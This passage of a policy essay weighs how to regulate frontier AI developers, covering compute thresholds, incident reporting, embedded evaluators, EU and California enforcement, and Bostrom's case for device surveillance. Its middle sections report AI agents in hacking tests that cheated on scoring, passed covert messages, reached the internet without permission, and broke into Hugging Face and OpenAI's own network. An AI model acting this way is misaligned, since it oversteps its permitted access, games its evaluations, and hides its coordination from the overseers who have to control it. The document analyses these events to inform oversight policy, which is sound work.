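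The easiest of these gaps to exploit is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". If training the teacher took 10^26 operations and training the student took 10^24, a law that counts only the student's training would miss 99% of the compute behind it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher's compute too, as the European Commission had also suggested. It argues against excluding repeated work and abandoned versions of a model, because developers could use these exclusions to hide much of the compute they used.

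Clear rules would settle most of these disputes, though they would need regular revision. A bigger risk in the United States is that states will resolve them differently, so that the same model is above the threshold in one state and below it in another, even though both nominally set it at 10^26 operations.

#### Too many models over a fixed line

A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year. Kumar and Manning expect more than three times as many models above 10^26 operations at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculates that the largest training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 operations if trends continue, which is 2,000 times California's threshold. Ball worries that by then the developer of a model just above 10^26 might be too small to comply with the law.

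Belfield proposes raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler suggest raising the threshold if officials learn that the models just above it are fairly safe, or if the number of companies becomes too large to supervise. They would review it as often as every couple of months. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions once a year, starting by January 2027, and the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

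### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should define a frontier developer instead of trying to define a frontier model. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

They compare frontier AI developers to banks, because a developer changes its models constantly and its customers depend on it to keep those models secure. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if the bank manages its affairs badly. Drugs can be approved separately because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

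This approach copes much better with technical change. OpenAI would have been a frontier developer in 2024 whether or not o1-mini crossed a compute threshold. A law about companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model:

- A developer could fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government then steals.
- An employee could sabotage the systems that keep the company's models secure.
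- A developer could combine a powerful model with a weaker one that knows dangerous facts about biology, creating a risk that neither model poses alone.
- Hundreds of small models could work together on a task that none of them could do separately.

The main weakness of thresholds based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. A start-up that spent $250 million on a single training run could pass 10^26 operations while spending far less than $1 billion a year, so a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover it. A $500 million revenue threshold would not cover it either, since it might have no revenue. Company-size thresholds could also exclude a small laboratory with a specialised biology model.

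Spending is also harder to check than it sounds. Companies already argue with tax authorities about what counts as research, and a developer near the spending threshold could move some of its work to a partner to stay below it. A law would therefore have to treat closely connected companies as one. Still, accountants have long dealt with such problems, while officials have almost no experience counting the compute used to produce a distilled model.

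Some recent proposals combine compute with company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June. It would cover companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework.

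24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports an objection from David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump chose as an adviser on AI. Sacks says the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that 10^25 no longer describes the frontier well. But if the bill keeps the framework's conditions on revenue and spending, a start-up could train a model of that size without being covered by the law, and his objection would apply mainly to companies that were already quite large.

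### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Officials ultimately want to know whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. A law could therefore apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous skills, such as hacking or biology. This would cover a dangerous model from a small company and leave out a huge model that could do little harm.

The drawback of a capability threshold is that someone has to test the model first. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then, someone could already have stolen the weights, or the model could have caused harm during a test. Officials who wait for test results also lose the chance to ask about security before training begins.

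Test results are also hard to interpret. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score, and no set of tests can cover every dangerous skill. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test is more informative than passing it. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a beginner make a weapon, but one that can might still be no help in a laboratory. Righetti suggests more realistic tests, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners do better with the model's help. Such a trial would be much more convincing, but it could take months.

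Capability tests also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful because the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, which shows that a company will sometimes report bad news about its own model. But it might have been less willing to do so if it could have avoided regulation altogether by running fewer tests.

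A government could do the testing itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does for some models. But it can't test every model, so it needs a way to choose among them that takes less work than testing.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk. They defend using it only to decide which models officials should examine more closely. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model. The test results, not the amount of compute, would then determine what safeguards the model needed.

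Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it costs little to calculate. Other measures may track risk better, but they lack at least one of these advantages. For example, developers can't know how many users a model will have before its release, or test its capabilities before it exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and can't replace one another.

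This is a good reply to Hooker's criticism when a threshold covers too many models. If a harmless model passes 10^25, its developer has to file a notice and run some tests, which is a modest expense beside a training run costing tens of millions of dollars. The reply is much weaker when a threshold covers too few. Officials can correct a false alarm by inspecting the model more closely, but they will never inspect a dangerous model below the threshold unless they have some other way to find it.

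For this reason, how a law combines its conditions matters as much as the thresholds it sets. If a developer must both pass 10^26 operations and earn $500 million, the law exempts small companies, including a start-up with one very capable model. If either condition is enough, the law covers that start-up, but it also covers large companies whose models are far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both options without choosing between them.

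The better choice depends on what the law requires. If developers only have to notify the government, the law can reasonably cover any that meet either condition, since an unnecessary notice does little harm. California partly does this, since a developer above 10^26 operations has some duties whatever its revenue. Expensive duties such as outside audits are easier to justify for companies that meet both conditions.

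Blocking a model is more serious still and needs evidence about the model itself. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The department could use a count of training operations to choose which models to examine, but not to show that a model poses such a risk.

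## Watching developers: training, internal use and release

After officials use a threshold to identify a frontier developer, they still have to decide when to look at what it is doing. A model can cause harm during training, during testing or use inside the company, at release, and while customers are using it. A rule that starts at release covers only the last two stages. In July 2026, for example, a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release took part in an attack on another company.

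Four laws set duties for these developers, although New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's duties come mainly from Articles 52 and 55 of the AI Act. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A "framework" is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks.

| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Added by New York or Illinois |
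|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations | None before training | New York: register the company |
| Framework | Send it to the Commission's AI Office | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | – |
| Internal use | Disputed | Send the state a summary of the risks every three months | – |
| Release | Evaluate the model, usually with outside experts, and report to the AI Office | Publish a report on the model's abilities and risks | – |
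| Security | Protect the model and the computers that hold it | Describe in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights | – |
| Incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | New York: 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Illinois: yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | New York: $3 million for a repeated violation |

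### Before and during training

Thieves can steal a model's weights during training, and training can teach the model unwanted behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. During the run, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behavior because it sometimes led to higher scores.

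Before a developer trains a model, officials can ask how large it will be, how the developer will protect it and what tests it will undergo. Belfield suggests that developers start by simply notifying the government before each frontier training run. Later, they might have to argue in writing that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do for their plants. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, though the policy would then restrict developers as well as monitor them.

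Deciding which training runs need a notice is hard. Belfield wrote in 2024 that each company could manage a frontier run only once or twice a year. But Ball points out that developers also update their models' weights almost every week, and OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June 2026 alone. Requiring a notice for every update would give officials more than they could review, but if only the largest runs required one, officials could miss the later training in which models learn undesirable behavior. A reasonable compromise would be one notice for each large new model and a short regular report on everything else.

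The EU already requires something like the first half of this. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, so the two-week deadline in Article 52 can expire before training begins. California imposes no such duty. The state can read a developer's framework but doesn't learn when a particular run starts.

Security is easier to check early because it doesn't depend on what the model turns out to be able to do. Belfield uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The events of July 2026 gave developers a second reason to improve their security, which is to keep their own agents from getting out.

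### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To find out the most a model can do, testers often turn off the safeguards that protect the public, which makes testing more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT settings could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test.

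Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The agents were meant to work separately but found a way to leave messages for each other.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score their work.

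The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The following week, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network.

About 95% of the agents in the attack used OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A law that applied only to released models would therefore have covered about 5% of the agents. It would not have covered the others later either, because OpenAI had no plans to release the internal model.

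OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations, and Meta has said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also named Google DeepMind and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. With so many organisations involved, it is hard to blame the July attack on one careless company.

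### Whether incident reports would have given a warning

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents attacked anyone:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and others going online |
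| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

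If California's 15-day deadline had started with the alarm on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June, in time for an official to ask whether the tests should continue.

But OpenAI probably would not have had to report the alarm. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury and a third involves catastrophic harm, none of which had happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that secretly exchange messages during a hacking test fit that description.

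Even under a wider definition, reporting would depend on the company understanding what it had seen. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board, although another team had noticed it weeks earlier. A report might not have helped much either, because a developer only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

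California's summaries of internal risk are more promising because developers must send them even if there hasn't been an accident. They are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. But only 46 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

A more basic problem in the EU is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this means the Act doesn't cover the July tests. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading may let the Commission punish a company for an escape, but it does very little for early warning, because the duty begins only after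 the model has got out.

To learn of the danger in time, a government would need reports of near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. It would also need to set a sensible threshold for reporting, because officials would have trouble finding the reports that mattered if developers had to report every broken rule in tests with tens of thousands of agents. Researchers at OpenAI told METR's team, for example, that their models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

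### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

Such an evaluator might have noticed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company used software to check its models' written reasoning for bad behaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the hacking tests that led to the attack. An outsider could have asked which tests had no monitoring, and why, without reading any messages between agents.

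OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI's researchers improved their monitoring methods after studying this attack, so the result doesn't show how well those methods would catch a different one. The company has also introduced a rule that staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An embedded evaluator could check whether staff follow this rule, including at night.

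The METR investigation gives some idea of how much access an evaluator needs. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and thought. After they complained that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigation also had limits that a government wouldn't accept in an inspection. OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network was out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although the team said it had noted every important removal. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their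 openness about the pressure is to their credit. But an evaluator with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about invitations.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. That is slow for a warning about one attack, but the findings could still come in time to change how a company trains its next model.

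### Release and open weights

Once a model is released, many more people can misuse it, and its developer can no longer fix it quietly. California requires developers to publish a report before release. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the report must summarise what the model can do, its intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the company's risk assessments.

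Belfield would eventually let regulators use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model can be released. California's law doesn't give regulators this power. The EU comes closer, because the AI Office can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

A company that sells access to a model can still fix a weak safeguard after release, but one that has published the weights can't change the copies other people run. Ball says developers of open-weight models often can't monitor use, and they can't guarantee most other safeguards because users can remove them.

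Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it knows little more than anyone else about what people do with the copies, so officials can no longer learn much about the model's use by watching the developer. Tests before release therefore have to find the problems that months of monitoring would reveal in a paid service. They should include versions that testers have deliberately retrained to ignore the safeguards, because some users will do the same.

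A developer can reduce the uncertainty by selling access first and publishing the weights later. In the first six months, it might learn that criminals had found an unexpected use for the model. The delay doesn't help with dangers that appear only when people modify the weights, and it makes the open model somewhat less valuable to researchers who can't pay for access.

This does not mean that governments should forbid open weights. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk, though he thought this could change. Requiring developers to test models thoroughly and share the results before releasing the weights would help officials notice if it did change.

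### How providers monitor paid access

When a customer sends a request to a paid model, software called a classifier can check the request, the answer or both for signs of misuse. It may block an answer about making a weapon, for example, or mark the account for closer attention. An employee may then read some of the conversation and decide whether to warn the customer or close the account. In serious cases the company may contact the police.

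Companies' privacy terms limit this monitoring. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy for developers using its models was to keep abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days, and some approved customers could have no records kept. Anthropic could keep a conversation it had flagged as a violation for up to two years. Hospitals have good reason to want short retention, but it also helps criminals avoid detection. If a provider keeps no records, a classifier can still block a single dangerous request, but nobody can later notice that 40 harmless-looking requests over three months added up to an attack.

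Instead of reading these conversations, a regulator can ask how many accounts the company closed, what kinds of misuse it found, and how often its classifiers missed something in tests. In the EU, developers of the most capable models already have to monitor them after release, and the AI Office has asked how they do it. Complaints are another source of information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* describes how a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

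Someone who cares about privacy could fairly object that this isn't very targeted, since OpenAI's software may check what any of its users type. But a provider has to process a request to answer it, and a user who dislikes its terms can choose another service or run a smaller model at home. A government that relied on this monitoring should still be careful about what it asks for, because demanding copies of ordinary conversations would bring it close to monitoring everybody.

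In July, a member of the public asking ChatGPT for help with hacking would have faced more safeguards than the agents in OpenAI's internal tests. The company had protected its paid service well ahead of its research systems. That is understandable for a business, but it is a poor way to prevent the most dangerous incidents.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office gained its main powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require changes. The office began by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and says that developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak's *AI companies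 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

The companies answered, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, about the summer's incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

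News reports in October said that the Commission was investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that the Commission usually starts by requesting information and that a formal investigation could follow. She also says that the companies did report incidents, but that the Commission learned about some cases from the press.

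Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents. These steps are routine after an incident and may establish who was responsible for the July attack, but a government can't rely on them to prevent another attack.

### Whether regulators have enough staff

A regulator needs experts whom developers also want to hire, probably for much more money. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, the AI Office had 140 staff before its new powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. That is little more than one safety employee for each company that received questions in August.

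Ball replies that there are only a few frontier developers, so a government can oversee them without a huge increase in staff. This is a good argument when the work is reading developers' frameworks and checking their security. If the AI Office gave most of its attention to the eight or so largest developers, it could assign several people to each.

It is less convincing for an investigation like METR's. Many of the agents' transcripts contained millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had two million, they would total roughly two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

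METR's team instead had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A regulator would therefore need more staff, its own computing budget and, preferably, an analysis model from a different developer.

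### Whether self-reporting is too weak

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify, for example, how much compute a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

The usual worry is that companies will lie. California's SB 53 helps by forbidding false statements about catastrophic risk, and an employee who knows the truth can report it through the EU AI Office's new whistleblower tool.

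The July attack points to a different weakness, since OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't understood. In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't seem to know what their agents are doing. A heavier fine for dishonesty wouldn't solve this, but an outside evaluator or a report from the victim might. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

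California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but victims often can't tell whether an AI model was involved in an attack, or which one. If officials received victims' reports along with developers' records of their tests, they could compare the dates of the incidents and the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may pass incident reports to the federal government and that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials acted on the reports.

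### Whether voluntary promises are worth much

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are sensible, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The promises about embedded evaluators have the same weakness, because a company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators found something embarrassing.

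The EU's experience suggests that voluntary cooperation isn't enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents about the summer's incidents before the Commission formally demanded any. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and used its legal powers to ask for more, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays.

A voluntary promise can be useful if a law gives it consequences. SB 53 leaves developers some choice of safeguards but makes them publish a framework and follow it, so the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules. The EU's Code of Practice works in a similar way. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. Signing was voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 bind them either way.

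Ball would instead reward developers that chose to accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies. The law would protect these developers from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models, and the risk of losing that protection would give them a financial reason to follow the rules. But in the July attack, OpenAI's own agents did the damage during the company's own test, with no customer involved. Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would have given OpenAI little reason to run that test more carefully.

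## What monitoring every AI-enabled device would take

Officials who watch only chips, data centres and developers won't see someone running a stolen model on a home computer, but a government that monitored every device might. The third premise of the argument for targeted oversight is that watching a few stages of the supply chain is far less intrusive, expensive and prone to error than watching everything. That is probably true, but there is a serious argument for monitoring every device despite these drawbacks.

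### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (useful inventions) or shades of grey (inventions that do some harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

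Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Luckily, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials that are already everywhere.
2. A few people would use it even if they were certain to get caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this.
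3. Threats of punishment don't stop these people. Secrecy fails because other scientists make the same discovery, and confiscation fails because there is too much to confiscate.
4. The only general solution left is for governments to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is preparing it.

One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom suggests that halving that number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, since for some technologies a single person would be enough to cause a catastrophe. For the same reason, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others, so he thinks the world might also need a global authority that could make every country take part.

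Bostrom describes such a system, using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone would have to wear a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would look for suspicious activity. If the AI found any, an official at a "patriot monitoring station" would watch the video and could question the wearer or send the police.

Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is only an example, and he doesn't work out what the cameras, computers and officials would cost. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

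Bostrom doesn't recommend building this. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. He also warns that a despotic government could use the tags to protect itself from rebellion, and that people who felt they were always on the record might become timid and conventional. A government could build the system and leave it switched off, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could switch it on. He still thinks that risk might be worth taking, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning.

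#### Whether the argument applies to AI

Even if all of this is true, AI may not be a black ball of this kind. Someone who designed a deadly virus on a laptop would still need laboratory supplies to make it, and those are easier to monitor than glass and batteries. Cyberattacks fit the argument better, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and a connection. But new hacking abilities have so far appeared first in a few frontier models, and officials who monitor those models should usually have more than a few days before the same abilities reach ordinary laptops.

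Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. He would check the backgrounds of people working in certain laboratories, track key equipment, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. These are forms of targeted oversight. He warns that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

Ball objects that absolute control over all AI development isn't achievable, because the technology spreads too quickly to small actors whom the state can't easily track. He thinks a government should aim for "a modicum of order" instead. This is a good objection to anyone who promises complete safety, but Bostrom could answer that partial control, though easier, is of little help if it isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe.

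Monitoring every device would also protect people less than the freedom tag would. The tag films a person's hands and screen whatever machine they are using, so it would capture someone assembling an unregistered computer, which a monitor inside a registered computer would miss. A government that wanted the protection Bostrom describes would have to watch people as well as their devices.

### Four kinds of device monitoring

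Device monitoring could mean anything from keeping a list of serial numbers to reading everything people type.

| Measure | What officials would learn | What it would reveal about the owner | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of devices | Who owns which machine | Name, address and how powerful the machine is | Buy one second-hand or abroad |
| Reports of which models run | The model, and when someone used it | Interests, habits and perhaps health | Alter the model so that the monitor doesn't recognise it |
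| Scanning of inputs and outputs | What people ask and what answers they get | Almost anything they have told the model | Delete the scanner or use a machine without one |
| Remote shut-off | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself, but the owner depends on officials' permission | Keep the machine offline, if it works that way |

A register is the least intrusive option and the least useful. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, but only for the high-end chips used in data centres, where a large purchase is worth noticing. A register of phones and computers would include nearly every adult in a rich country, so an entry would give officials no reason to look more closely.

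Officials would learn more from reports of which models people run. A monitor could calculate a fingerprint of a model's weights and compare it with a list of dangerous models. But even reports about harmless models can reveal private facts. If someone ran a model made for people with depression at 3 a.m. every night, officials could infer that the person was probably depressed, even if the person hadn't told their family.

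Scanning a model's inputs and outputs is the only one of these measures that could show what someone is planning. It would also be the most intrusive, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Providers can already check conversations with paid models, so scanning a phone would add something only when the model runs on the phone. Models small enough to run on a phone are much less capable than frontier models.

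Remote shut-off is a restriction, although its supporters might present it as part of a monitoring system. It could stop an attack that scanning revealed. It would also be extremely dangerous, because a hostile government that stole the means of sending the command could switch off another country's computers, including those in its hospitals.

Sastry and colleagues explore ways to monitor what chips do while protecting privacy, and to enforce rules remotely through the chips. But the first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from any such system.

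### How many devices there are

People own several billion phones and computers. How many of them can run AI depends on what counts as AI. Face detection in an iPhone's camera uses machine learning, and if that counts as AI, nearly every smartphone in use would need a monitor. Far fewer devices can run a language model without an internet connection, but the number rises as people replace old phones and as developers make small models better. A law written to cover only today's more powerful devices would therefore cover most devices within several years.

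Data-centre AI chips are much rarer. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimated that they made up about 0.00026% of chips made in 2022, or one in about 385,000. This figure exaggerates the difference between the two policies, because most other chips do simple jobs in things like cars and washing machines and could never run a language model. The share has presumably grown with the AI boom since then, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about one chip in 3,850.

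### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a government could somehow monitor 5 billion devices, and that people were using 5,000 of them to prepare a serious attack. The monitor detects 99% of the misused devices and wrongly raises an alarm about 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to see how the sum works:

true alarms = 5,000 × 0.99 = 4,950

false alarms = (5,000,000,000 − 5,000) × 0.001 ≈ 5,000,000

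Now suppose the government uses an equally accurate test on 300 customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, three of whom are doing something dangerous.

| | Every device | Large compute customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number watched | 5 billion | 300 |
| Offenders | 5,000 | 3 |
| True alarms | 4,950 | about 3 |
| False alarms | about 5 million | about 0.3 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | about 1 in 1,000 | about 10 in 11 |

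The share of device alarms that are correct depends mainly on the false alarm rate and how rare offenders are. The detection rate hardly affects it, since catching every offender would add only 50 true alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent device in a million, a thousandth of the rate the example assumes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to device monitoring because it assumes an offender behind one in 100 large customers but only one in a million devices. If large customers were as honest as device owners, an alarm about one of them would also be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. The accuracy of targeted oversight in this example therefore comes from the first premise, that the danger is concentrated in a few places, and not from watching fewer people. Having only 300 customers does guarantee that few innocent ones get investigated,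 and officials could even skip the test and visit them all.

The number of investigators needed to check false alarms depends on how often the monitor makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of devices each year, it would produce 5 million false alarms. At an hour each, about 2,500 full-time investigators could check them all for the whole world, and a supporter of device monitoring could reasonably argue that this is manageable. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of devices every day, the same work would need more than 900,000 investigators.

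A second test could help too. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 4,900 true alarms and 5,000 false ones would remain, so an alarm would be right about half the time. In practice, the two tests would probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, a novelist who asks how a character might poison a reservoir could set off both.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm the attack would do. Bostrom imagines that after attackers had destroyed several cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the example here, about a thousand innocent owners would be flagged for every real offender, though most of them would face only an investigation. Many people would think this worthwhile if any one of the 5,000 offenders could start a pandemic, but almost nobody would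 if the offenders were planning frauds.

### Scanning on phones

No government has monitored AI on every device, but companies and lawmakers have already considered searching everyone's phone for something else. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, explain how this kind of system works:

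1. A child-protection organisation makes a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprint of a picture stays nearly the same if someone resizes it or saves it in another format.
2. The phone company installs the list on every phone as part of an ordinary software update.
3. The phone calculates fingerprints of its owner's pictures and compares them with the list.
4. If a picture matches, the company's servers may check it again, and then a person may look at it. The company can report a confirmed match to the police.

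Apple's version searched only for images that were certainly illegal, used cryptography to hide everything else from the company, and exempted customers who didn't back up their photos to iCloud. This exemption protected privacy, but it also let anyone with illegal images avoid the search by not using the backup. Apple later dropped the plan. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, links to his own post of 7 December 2022 about the withdrawal.

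#### The security costs

Abelson and colleagues are 14 computer scientists and security experts, including RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest. They call this kind of scanning automated bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. They conclude that Apple didn't produce a secure and trustworthy design, even though it used some of the best people in the field.

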